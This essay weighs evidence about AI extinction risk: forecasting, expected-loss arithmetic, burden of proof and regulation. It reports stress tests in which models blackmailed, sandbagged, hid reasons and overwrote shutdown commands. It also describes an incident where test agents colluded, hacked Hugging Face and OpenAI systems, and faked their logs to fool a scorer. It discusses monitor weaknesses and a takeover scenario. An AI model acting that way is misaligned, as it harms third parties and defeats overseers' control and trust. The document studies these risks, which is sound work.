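The later forecasts in this range also have problems, so its middle is not necessarily the sensible view. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

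Another example concerns how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Researchers who had data up to April 2026 predicted a 50% horizon of seven minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, they report that Astra probably already manages between 15 and 40 minutes. ("No-CoT" means without a chain of thought.)

Forecasters have therefore been wrong in both directions, sometimes within the same year. Kokotajlo moved his dates later and then earlier again. Joyce argued that an estimate is more stable when more evidence supports it, so a median that can move by a year or more after one report has little evidence behind it. Even if 2027 is poorly supported, a late date like 2050 needs its own evidence, such as a bottleneck that would be hard to remove.

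A wide range of dates seems more reasonable than a single year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that people now treat superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028 and nobody had tried to slow progress.

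### From a capable system to everyone's death

None of these forecasts gives a date for extinction, and neither do most of the alarmed statements that followed METR's study. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano as seeing "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or the government is overthrown. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, and that such systems could easily overpower humanity in a conflict. But people could survive the disaster Christiano describes, and the systems Cotra describes might not try to overpower humanity.

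To get from "AI will be capable enough by 2030" to "AI will have killed everyone by 2030", someone also has to argue that:

- People will give the system enough access to do great harm, or it will obtain that access itself.
- It will be hostile to people, or so indifferent to them that it pursues something incompatible with their survival.
- Safeguards will fail, and nobody will stop the system in time.
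- It will have, or be able to acquire, the physical means to kill everyone, including people in remote places.
- All of this will happen before the end of 2030.

METR's tasks measure none of these things. Davila Montenegro argues that turning a benchmark trend into a deadline for catastrophe requires a causal model, which a benchmark doesn't provide. Progress in software is also weak evidence of progress in the physical world. METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen. A superintelligence might overcome such limits quickly, or get people to do the physical work, but that claim needs its own argument.

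An example with invented numbers shows how much these claims matter. Suppose there is a 25% chance that an AI capable of killing everyone will exist by the end of 2030. The probability that it causes extinction by then can't exceed 25%, even if such a system would certainly be lethal at once. Now suppose it would eventually cause extinction in 20% of cases, and that half of those extinctions would come before the deadline. The probability is then:

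0.25 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.025, or 2.5%

Only the first input has data behind it, and the data are indirect. Trends in time horizons and research speed are some evidence about when very capable systems will arrive, but nobody knows what score would show that a system could kill everyone. The evidence for the 20% consists of theoretical arguments, survey opinions, and experiments on much weaker models, and there are no measurements for the 50%.

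Suppose METR's findings persuade someone to raise the first input from 25% to 75%. If she changes nothing else, her total triples to 7.5%. But she should probably raise the last input too, because a system that arrives in 2027 has three more years to cause extinction before the deadline than one that arrives at the end of 2030. Raising it from 50% to 80% would bring her total to 12%.

The first input also depends on what people decide to do. The AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for one. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him and that Jensen Huang and President Trump did not. A forecast of what will happen has to allow for the chance that companies or governments slow development, so its date could be later than that of a forecast that assumes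 they won't.

### Predicting the outcome without the year

Some of the people most worried about extinction don't think their case depends on a particular date, such as 2030. Nate Soares told CNN that the death of literally everyone is the most likely outcome. In a report carried by Scripps News, Thomas Larsen said of superintelligence that "it's going to happen unless we take deliberate steps to stop it".

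It can be reasonable to predict that something will happen without knowing when. If a town pumps water out of a well faster than rain replaces it, an engineer can say that the well will run dry without knowing whether it will take five years or fifteen. Rainfall and demand affect the date much more than the outcome. Similarly, someone might think that companies will keep improving AI until they build a superintelligence, and that they won't know how to control it, but have little idea how long this will take. A missed date would then be only weak evidence against that view.

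However, the engineer has measured how fast the water is falling and knows that wells run dry, while the equivalent claims about superintelligence are disputed. The date superintelligence arrives can also affect the outcome, because a later date gives people more time to solve alignment, agree on limits or discover that the danger was smaller than they feared.

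## Experiments on models and incidents in the world

Before an AI system could kill everyone, it would have to pursue something its developers did not want and carry on when people tried to stop it. Researchers look for early forms of this behaviour by putting current models in situations that tempt them to misbehave. They also got a large real-world case to study in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. An agent is a model that carries out a task by running commands on a computer, sometimes for days.

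### Stress tests of current models

In June 2025 Anthropic published its *agentic misalignment* tests of 16 models. In the best-known scenario, a model played an assistant with a goal at a fictional company. It found emails showing that an employee who might block the goal was having an affair. The model could protect its goal by blackmailing the employee, and some models did.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, reviewed this experiment and others like it for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The table gives some of the results they discuss.

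| What researchers set up | What models did |
|---|---|
| A maths test, with a warning that a model scoring above 50% would not be released | Scored lower than without the warning |
| A share-trading job, with pressure to make money and an illegal insider tip | Sometimes hid the real reason for a trade from the manager |
| A chess game against a much stronger program | OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position in 74% of games, DeepSeek R1 in 8% |
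| A series of maths problems, with an order to shut down partway through | Sometimes overwrote the shutdown command |
| A quiz with a hint about the right answer | Often used the hint, but mentioned it in their written reasoning only 20–30% of the time |

These results show that models can behave in such ways, but not how often they do so in ordinary use. Suppose a model blackmails someone in half the trials of a scenario, and a similar situation comes up in one real conversation in a million. The model would blackmail someone in only one conversation in two million, but with a billion conversations a week that would still mean 500 cases a week. The experiments measure only the rate in the trials, and nobody has a good estimate of how often such situations arise in ordinary use.

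### The comparison with talking apes

Summerfield and colleagues compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and many people concluded that she could combine words to make new meanings. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimp, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim used all 16 signs of one "sentence" to beg for an orange. After Terrace published his results, funding for the field collapsed.

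Summerfield and colleagues think that research on *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues misaligned goals, is making similar mistakes, such as relying on anecdotes. In a famous example, GPT-4 hired a person online to solve a puzzle that keeps bots out of websites, and claimed to be blind. People who repeat the story seldom add that a researcher suggested the hiring website and did the browsing.

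Many of the studies also lack a proper comparison. In one, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did, which may show only that models follow instructions. A model told both to finish its problems and to shut down has to disobey one instruction, and it might waver in the same way if the conflicting instructions were about something trivial. Anthropic acknowledged in its supplementary material that the blackmail scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure.

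Their last objection is to words such as "pretends" and "willing". We can't tell from an actor's convincing performance as a gangster how the actor behaves at home. A model can likewise play many roles, and it is unclear which, if any, shows what the model would do elsewhere.

The critique is a good reason not to treat a blackmail rate as a forecast, but contrived tests can still be useful. Carmakers crash cars into concrete blocks to learn what breaks, even though such crashes are rare on the road. Summerfield and colleagues do not claim that scheming is impossible, or even unlikely in future models. They write that they want better methods because they take the risk seriously.

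They noted that researchers had already begun adding control conditions and registering their analyses in advance. A more recent comparison comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises computer infrastructure while it works on hacking tasks. It then gave the model the instructions and surrounding software it has in ChatGPT, and found that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100. Only the instructions and software changed, so the result is easier to interpret than a single alarming rate.

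A hundredfold reduction might still not be enough. If 5% of 20,000 agents attacked infrastructure, that would be 1,000 agents, and a hundredfold reduction would leave ten. In July, a single agent started the message board that the others used to organise the attack.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) graded the available tests by how well they measure what they are meant to measure. It found some evidence that current and near-term models have properties that could contribute to a loss of control, but judged the overall case weak. It attributed this weakness to immature tests and warned readers not to conclude that the risk is low.

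### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent software with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden code, or *flag*. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, without internet access. Most of those involved in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. OpenAI applied fewer safeguards than it does to its public products, to find out what the models could do.

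Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Stuck agents looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software. These 198 unsolved tasks accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another group that studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what followed. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. They divided up the work, gave one another orders, and recruited agents for experiments that would probably make those agents fail their own tasks, choosing ones that were near the end of their allotted time. About 700 agents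 took part in breaking into Hugging Face on 11 July. They gained control of many of its servers and obtained some private data.

Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. METR thinks some outside process probably shut them down, but does not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Agents then turned to OpenAI's own networks and gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI's staff discovered what had happened only after a security alert on 19 July.

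OpenAI could have found out what the agents were doing much earlier. The agents had been leaving one another messages since 12 May, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity later that month. On 4 July, heavy use by the agents crashed the software store. Staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests without understanding what the agents had been doing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signals that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

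### What the agents were trying to do

Early reports suggested that the agents wanted to steal answers. In July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the agents might not have considered this cheating, and quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR's investigation changed part of this account.

Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had found it, so most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer. METR examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' work, and 21 in helping their peers. AI systems did the counting, and METR did not have time to check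 it in detail. The scorer did not check how agents had found their flags, so they could have submitted them and received full marks without attacking anyone.

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. Others set odd limits on what they would do. For example, agents using stolen access to computers decided not to send a researcher a polite email asking for data, because they considered it social engineering.

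At least a fifth of the agents that METR studied showed interest in falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records contained faked entries, though the ones METR found were small, obvious tests. When the agents wrote down their reasons, they almost always wrote about fooling the scorer and very rarely about fooling people. But the methods they developed also altered the records that human investigators later read.

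An unusual limitation of METR's findings is that an AI model did most of the analysis, because there was far too much material for three people to read. The model was GPT-5.6 Sol, the same OpenAI model that about 5% of the attacking agents ran on. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose records it was reading, and one of its summaries failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour had been malicious and deceptive. METR did not catch the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

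One of the main objections to the stress tests doesn't apply to the attack. Nobody had written a scenario in which hacking Hugging Face was the only option, and the agents had been instructed to use only the intended flaw. Obedience can't explain why the first agents broke those instructions, but it may help explain why so many others joined, since OpenAI trains its models to cooperate with other agents in some settings. One agent hesitated over unauthorised activity until another posted "GO", which it treated as permission.

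But the attack took place in unusual conditions, with reduced safeguards, impossible tasks and very long running times. The figure of 700 out of 1,200 probably understates how often agents joined when they had the chance. METR counted 533 agents that had been active on the message board since well before the attack began, and over 90% of them took part in the attack. Many of the others among the 1,200 had probably stopped running or had not yet arrived. On the other hand, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 were only a few per cent of the total, and most agents never had the chance to join.

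### How far this was from a loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published in February, defines a loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The attack met only the first condition, so it was not a loss of control under this definition. OpenAI's agents operated outside anyone's control for more than a week in July, but once people noticed, Hugging Face locked them out and OpenAI began shutting down the tests. The recovery disrupted OpenAI's research and delayed its training runs, but it was far from extremely costly or impossible.

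In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeated the February report's conclusion that current systems can't cause a loss of control, but added that evidence of some of the component abilities was growing. It cited that report for the conclusion, so the two documents should not count as independent judgements. The February report also said that pre-release tests often fail to predict how a model behaves in the world.

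In July, METR found crude coordination between hundreds of AI agents and crude attempts to falsify records. Both would help AI systems escape control. METR did not find agents that tried to survive indefinitely, copy themselves out of reach or resist a human trying to stop them.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that even permanent losses of control would vary in severity, with some leaving people alive but marginalised. Breaking into a software company is little evidence that an AI system could meet RAND's requirements for causing extinction, such as gaining control of key physical systems.

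### Fixable faults or failing control

Much of OpenAI's account supports Ng's view that the attack exposed engineering problems that people can solve. OpenAI traced the attack to faults such as impossible tasks with no safe way to give up, and training that had rewarded cheating. It has begun training models to report broken tasks and to distrust instructions from unknown agents. OpenAI also has AI monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It concluded that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, though that may be optimistic because it improved some of its monitoring with hindsight. Still, people who read about the attack reasonably asked why OpenAI hadn't run the tests on computers with no connection to anything else.

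Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, is much more pessimistic. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes in a personal capacity that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", compared with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier. She thinks agents will probably be *able* to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company within another six months. They might then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer, more capable models. If the company gave AI more and more of its work, the hidden operation could come to control how the company builds future systems. Governments and armies might by then depend on those systems.

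Her "more than 50%" is a distance, not a probability, and its units are unclear. The attack showed progress in scale, cooperation and deception. The later steps in her scenario depend on other things, including what companies delegate and whether anyone notices, so they could be much harder than the earlier ones. She gives a date only for the first step. Agents that are able to run a hidden operation also won't necessarily do so.

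A likelihood ratio can show how much the attack should move someone between these two views. Suppose a person starts with a 20% probability that developers are losing control as AI becomes more capable, and 80% that they will keep fixing faults fast enough. She thinks an incident this serious had an 80% chance of happening by now if control is failing. But she gives it a 50% chance even if developers will keep up, since companies were running powerful agents with weak safeguards, and new technologies often have bad accidents early on. The likelihood ratio is 80 / 50, or 1.6. Her odds that control is failing rise from 1:4 to 1.6:4, which raises her probability from 20% to about 29%.

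These percentages are invented, and someone who thought competent engineers would almost never allow such an attack should change their mind much more. If the 50% were 10%, the same calculation would give 67%. But one more failure can't be strong evidence for or against Ng's comparison with aviation, which already allows for serious failures along the way.

The effect on the risk of extinction would be smaller in absolute terms. If the same person put the chance of extinction by the end of 2030 at 5% given that control is failing, and at almost zero otherwise, the attack would raise her overall estimate from 1% to about 1.4%.

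Events after the repairs should be more informative. Suppose she thinks that, with the new safeguards running, the chance of another serious break-in within a year is 60% if control is failing and 15% if the engineers are succeeding. A break-in would then raise her estimate that control is failing from 29% to about 62%. A year without one would lower it to about 16%, provided that people had a good chance of detecting such a break-in. The operation Cotra fears would be hidden, so companies would need to test how well they can find one, for example by having agents try to hide one in a controlled exercise and checking whether the monitors catch them.

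If the agents' behaviour improves, it would also help to know why. During one of the training runs behind the research model, OpenAI found rising rates of complex cheating and of unauthorised messages between agents. If the next models cheat less on the same tests, that would favour Ng's view. But OpenAI's monitors rely heavily on the agents' written reasoning, and Summerfield and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which models under this kind of monitoring seemed to learn to hide their intentions. Fewer signs of alarming intentions in that reasoning would therefore mean little unless the agents also took fewer alarming actions.

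METR has proposed investigations that could address this, as The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Outside researchers would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI did not include these questions in the scope of METR's July investigation.

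### Ng's rogue system and the alarm that should follow

The first step in Ng's 2023 calculation is that a leading AI system sets out to wipe out humanity, which he gave a probability of less than 0.1%. In July, agents ignored their instructions and did things that would be serious crimes if people did them, but they were trying to pass a test. Neither OpenAI nor METR reported an agent that aimed to kill anyone, so Ng's first step did not happen.

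The attack weakens one of Ng's reasons for that low figure, which is that advanced systems know people want them to obey the law. Many of the agents knew they were doing something wrong, and it seldom stopped them. Ng could reply that a system willing to break into a server might still refuse to commit murder. The agents' refusal to send an unwanted email suggests that some of their limits held, though that limit prevented only a minor harm and the attack on Hugging Face continued.

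The agents' lack of murderous goals does not confirm Ng's 0.1%. Even if all 1,200 had been independent trials, finding no such goal would rule out only rates above about 0.25%, at 95% confidence. They were not independent, since about 95% were copies of one model. Killing people also would not have obviously helped them pass the test.

Ng then estimated a chance below 1% that the other leading AI systems would fail to notice and stop the rogue one. METR searched about 1,300 records for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so. Some thought reporting was not their job or saw no way to do it, and some reported problems to the message board instead.

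However, these agents were a poor test of Ng's safeguard, because they were hundreds of copies of the system that had gone wrong, and he had in mind other leading AI systems. A monitor used only to look for misbehaviour is a better comparison, and OpenAI thinks its monitors would have flagged the attack in time. But METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that a model can also judge related models leniently. The attack therefore gives companies a reason to use monitors that differ from the systems they watch, and suggests that Ng's 1% is too low wherever companies don't.

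Correcting that figure can raise his estimate at most a hundredfold. If other AI systems never raised the alarm, their chance of failing would be 100% instead of 1%, and his total would rise from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000. An argument for 1% would also have to show that AI systems are much more likely than Ng thought to adopt a murderous goal or to gain the means to carry it out.

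## Deciding under weak evidence

Calling a risk negligible means judging that it isn't worth reducing. That judgement depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, and what it would take to make it less likely. Most people accept a roughly 1 in 10 million chance of dying when they drive across town, but they might well refuse the same chance of everyone dying, or at least ask what they would get in return.

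### Expected deaths and the price of preventing them

A common way to compare risks is by *expected loss*, the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. About 8.3 billion people are alive today. *Written Statement of Andrew Ng* puts the chance of extinction by AI at 1 in 10 million, in a calculation Ng called hypothetical. The table compares that figure with the superforecasters' median and with a round 1%.

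| Probability of extinction | Period | Expected deaths | Expected deaths per year, if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million (Ng's illustration) | 100 years | 830 | 8 |
| 0.38% (superforecasters' median) | Late 2022 to 2100 | 32 million | 400,000 |
| 1% (an example) | Late 2026 to the end of 2030 | 83 million | 20 million |

The figure of 830 deaths is an average over two outcomes, one in which AI kills everyone and one in which it doesn't. The totals also cover different periods, so they are not directly comparable. The yearly figures are easier to compare, but they assume an even spread over each period.

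Suppose a safety programme costs $1 billion and would remove one hundredth of the risk, whatever the risk is. On Ng's figure, it would prevent about eight expected deaths, at $120 million each. Governments of rich countries often spend several million dollars to prevent a death, but not $120 million. If the risk were 0.38%, the programme would cost about $3,200 per death prevented, and at 1% about $1,200, both far less than those governments often spend. If the programme cost only $10 million, it would be worth paying for even on Ng's figure, at $1.2 million per death.

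Someone could therefore accept Ng's estimate and still want some cheap precautions, or accept an estimate of 1% and oppose every proposed measure. Some critics of AI safety research argue that nobody can usefully study systems that don't exist yet, and that companies, universities and governments already spend plenty on the problem. If they are right, the programme would remove far less than one hundredth of the risk, and its cost per death prevented would no longer be low.

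The same precaution is worth 38,000 times as much under the superforecasters' figure as under Ng's, and nobody has measurements that show which figure is closer to the truth. The "one hundredth" is also a guess. Calculating expected loss helps identify which guesses a decision depends on, but it doesn't make them more accurate.

Forecasts also include guesses about what people will do. A reader who commented on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* pointed out that if we were certain to deflect any asteroid that threatened us, the chance of extinction by asteroid would be about zero, but we would still need to deflect them. A superforecaster who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38% is presumably assuming that companies and governments will take some precautions, so her estimate is not a reason to drop them. The reader doubted that anyone could estimate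 the risk without precautions, because companies try to make AI systems controllable anyway to sell them.

### Who has to justify the estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor base their rule about the burden of evidence on the view that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their main example is a ban on releasing AI models openly. The companies and researchers who use such models would lose the most. The government would have to explain to them why a speculative risk justified the ban, and experts' guesses of 3% would be a weak explanation.

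They favour policies that suit a range of estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development because they think restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. The reader who asked whether uncertainty also undermines low estimates suggested checking whether a policy would still be good enough if the risk were high.

A measure chosen only because it would help even if AI posed little danger might be far too weak if the danger is great, just as a smoke alarm is worth buying for any house but can't put out a fire.

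Who must justify their probability estimate also depends on who is imposing on whom. A government that bans a model restricts the people who wanted to use it, while a company that builds a system with some chance of killing everyone imposes that risk on people who never agreed to it. Drug companies have to show that a medicine is safe before they sell it, and few people think this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

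However, a drug company can run a trial, and neither side in the argument about extinction can do anything comparable. A developer can't prove that a future superintelligence will be harmless, for the reason Ng gave about proving a negative, and a critic can't prove that it will be lethal. If the standard of proof is high enough, whoever has the burden of proof loses. Assigning that burden therefore more or less decides the policy, but it provides no evidence about how likely extinction is.

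### Precaution and Pascal's wager

People who favour precaution argue that when a harm is irreversible, as extinction is, a credible mechanism should be enough to justify action, even if nobody can give a reliable probability. With most other dangers, a society can wait for the first injuries, study them and then write rules.

History offers some support for taking a risk seriously before any harm is observed. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway on the ozone layer. Scientists predicted damage to it before anyone had detected any, and their prediction led people to look for it. The paper also cites the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose nine successful flights encouraged engineers to neglect warnings before it exploded on its tenth launch in 1986. Nine safe flights are weak evidence of safety.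 Laplace's rule, applied to those flights alone, would have given the tenth a 1 in 11 chance of failing.

But the argument depends heavily on what counts as "credible". The scientists who worried about ozone had a chemical theory that others could test, whereas the proposed routes from AI to extinction include steps that nobody can test yet. Specialists such as Eric Xing also think some of those steps are much harder than the people proposing them suppose.

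The precautionary principle can also apply to restrictions on AI. Ng told the senators that AI could help people respond to climate change and pandemics, and that anyone counting the catastrophic risks it adds should also count those it reduces. If every credible route to disaster were a reason to stop, governments might have to forbid both building AI and refusing to build it. To use the principle, they have to weigh one danger against the other, which requires at least rough probabilities.

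The usual objection to acting on small chances of enormous harm is that it resembles Pascal's wager. The philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if God is unlikely to exist, because an eternity in hell would be infinitely bad. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same reasoning among people who count everyone who might ever be born as well as the living. If someone estimates that there could be 10^20 future people, even a one in a trillion chance of extinction would mean 100 million expected deaths, more than would be expected from a 1% chance of killing everyone alive today. Preventing extinction would then take priority over everything else, however weak the evidence, and anyone who could describe a new way for humanity to end could demand money to prevent it.

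The reply to the Pascal's wager objection is that 1% is not a tiny probability. Most people would refuse to board an aeroplane with a 1% chance of crashing, and their refusal would not be a case of Pascal's wager. The case for action at 1% also doesn't depend on counting future generations, because a 1% chance of extinction means 83 million expected deaths among people already alive.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this, and object here to the evidence rather than the arithmetic. They write that a 1% risk would justify drastic measures, perhaps including a halt to AI development, even without counting future people. That is why they think it matters so much that no method supports the 1% figure.

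Weak evidence is a reason to discount the 1% estimate, but it is unclear by how much. Someone who thinks the estimate has only a 10% chance of being about right, and otherwise puts the risk at one in a million, should use roughly 0.1%, which still means more than 8 million expected deaths. But she would have to justify the 10%, because assigning the same chance without justification could also make Ng's murderous aliens a priority. Incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face are a reason to investigate the risk from AI, though they don't establish that it is 1%.

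### Acting early or waiting

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *evidence dilemma* for the problem governments face because AI changes quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Acting early may commit them to rules that do no good, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Governments can easily act too early or too late. Some acted early by deciding which AI models to regulate based on the amount of computing power used in training. Developers then found that they could also improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers questions, so a threshold based on training may miss some powerful systems. Waiting is also risky, because a major law typically takes years to draft and pass. If the length of tasks that AI can do kept doubling every 3.6 months, a law that took two years would come into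 force when models could handle tasks about 100 times as long as when lawmakers began.

Waiting makes sense if a clear warning is likely to come before the harm is irreversible, and if people could act on it in time. Both conditions hold for many AI risks, such as fraud or biased hiring software. But Bengio and colleagues found it hard even to say what would count as a warning of loss of control. They reported that researchers lack detailed accounts of how it would happen and can't reliably tell how today's behaviour would carry over to stronger systems. Setting a level of capability at which governments should require safeguards is also difficult.

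The dilemma has already affected legislation. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill meant to prevent disasters. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom to reject it, arguing that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Newsom vetoed it and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

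### Whether demanding proof delays the proof

That year Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, including Narayanan, argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the evidence for a risk should meet a high standard before lawmakers adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues replied in February 2025 that such a standard can make the evidence harder to get.

Casper and colleagues base their argument on the distinction between *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems, and *process* regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. They accept that poor evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because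 those rules produce information.

Companies will not always provide evidence of danger voluntarily. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, which sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Lawyers also advise companies to be careful about recording dangers, since an engineer's email about a design fault could help somebody sue. A company that follows this advice may have less evidence to show a government even if it later wants to cooperate.

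A year without reported break-ins is weaker evidence of safety when many break-ins go unreported. Take the person whose estimate that developers were losing control would fall from 29% to about 16% after a year without another serious break-in. That assumes she would hear about every break-in. If the public heard about only one in three, a year without reports would lower her estimate only to about 26%. Sceptics should therefore want incident reporting as much as anybody, because it would make an absence of reports better evidence that developers were keeping control.

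When companies hold the evidence and don't have to share it, a high standard of proof delays the research needed to meet that standard. It causes less delay when outsiders can test a released model themselves. No reporting rule could produce measurements of a superintelligence that doesn't exist, so evidence about the final steps to extinction would stay weak under any rule.

Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's tactics. In 1965 a doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", and recent letters about AI sound uncomfortably similar. The comparison is a useful warning about motives. But by 1965 researchers had followed many thousands of smokers and counted how many died. Nobody has anything like that for extinction by AI, so calling for more evidence may be reasonable here, even though it was a bad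 excuse for delay on smoking. Casper and colleagues add that five of the 17 researchers had ties to AI companies that their article didn't disclose. Readers should have known this, but it doesn't show that the article was wrong.

The two sides then moved closer together. In July 2025 all 17 researchers, joined by three new co-authors, proposed ways for governments to produce evidence and listed their own ties to companies. They asked for testing before release, more public disclosure by companies, monitoring of harm after release, and legal protection for outside researchers. Someone who tries to get past a model's safeguards to study them usually breaks the company's terms of service, and may lose access or face legal action. The co-authors also acknowledged that some industries, such as tobacco, had used calls for evidence as an excuse for inaction.

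Both groups now support most of the same process rules. Neither has said how much evidence would be enough to justify stopping AI development.

California took a similar course. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) presented the findings of a working group that had engaged with Governor Newsom. The state has since passed SB 53, which Bengio and colleagues list among laws that require developers to share some information about risks.

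### What each measure has to assume

The measures that people propose need very different amounts of evidence.

| Measure | Main costs | What would make it worth doing |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Paperwork and possible lawsuits | Serious failures happen, and outsiders wouldn't hear of them otherwise |
| Outside testing | Time, money and access to confidential systems | Outsiders find faults that developers miss or play down |
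| Conditional commitments | Little until a system reaches the agreed threshold, then delay | Tests can detect the threshold, and companies keep their word |
| A pause by one company | Lost time and revenue | The company has a known fault that it can fix in the meantime |
| A pause by every company | Delayed benefits, enforcement, and perhaps a lead over rival countries | The risk is substantial, and the pause would reduce it a good deal |

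Governments can justify incident reporting without estimating the probability of extinction. Constantin reported that the European Union's AI Act lists loss of control and models that copy themselves as possible systemic risks, alongside help with chemical and biological weapons, disinformation and accidents in critical sectors. Lawmakers could agree on duties to assess and report these risks without agreeing on how likely any of them was. When Casper and colleagues compared the EU and six countries in February 2025, only the EU had fully adopted incident reporting, and none of the seven fully required independent risk assessments.

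Ng supports some of this. He told the senators that large platforms should have to give information to government agencies, researchers and journalists. But he listed "burdensome reporting requirements" for AI software among the rules that big companies might welcome, because small competitors and open-source projects would struggle to comply. He proposed stricter rules for applications that reach more people, arguing that an AI system with 100 million users is far riskier than a research project with 100.

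The attack on Hugging Face is an awkward case for that rule, because the research model behind most of it had no public users. Casper and colleagues propose that developers register their most powerful systems whether or not they release them. They also defend thresholds based on computing power, which Ng compares to regulating motors by horsepower. They argue that a crude threshold does little harm in a registration rule, because at worst some companies fill in forms unnecessarily. The same threshold could do much more damage if it determined who could publish an open model.

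Conditional, or if-then, commitments let people agree on safeguards before they settle their disagreement about probability. A company promises that if its tests show a certain dangerous ability, it will add particular safeguards or stop. Someone who thinks the ability is decades away gives up almost nothing by agreeing, and someone who expects it next year gets a safeguard. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers applied stronger safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that new models had crossed a threshold.

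But companies write these promises and decide whether they have kept them. In the version of OpenAI's framework that Bengio and colleagues describe, OpenAI would halt development at the "Critical" level until its safeguards met a matching standard. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach that level for cyberattacks. Two days later it began releasing the model with its most dangerous abilities restricted. The safeguards may well have been good enough, but Bengio and colleagues note that there is no established way to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. Companies can also change their promises. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

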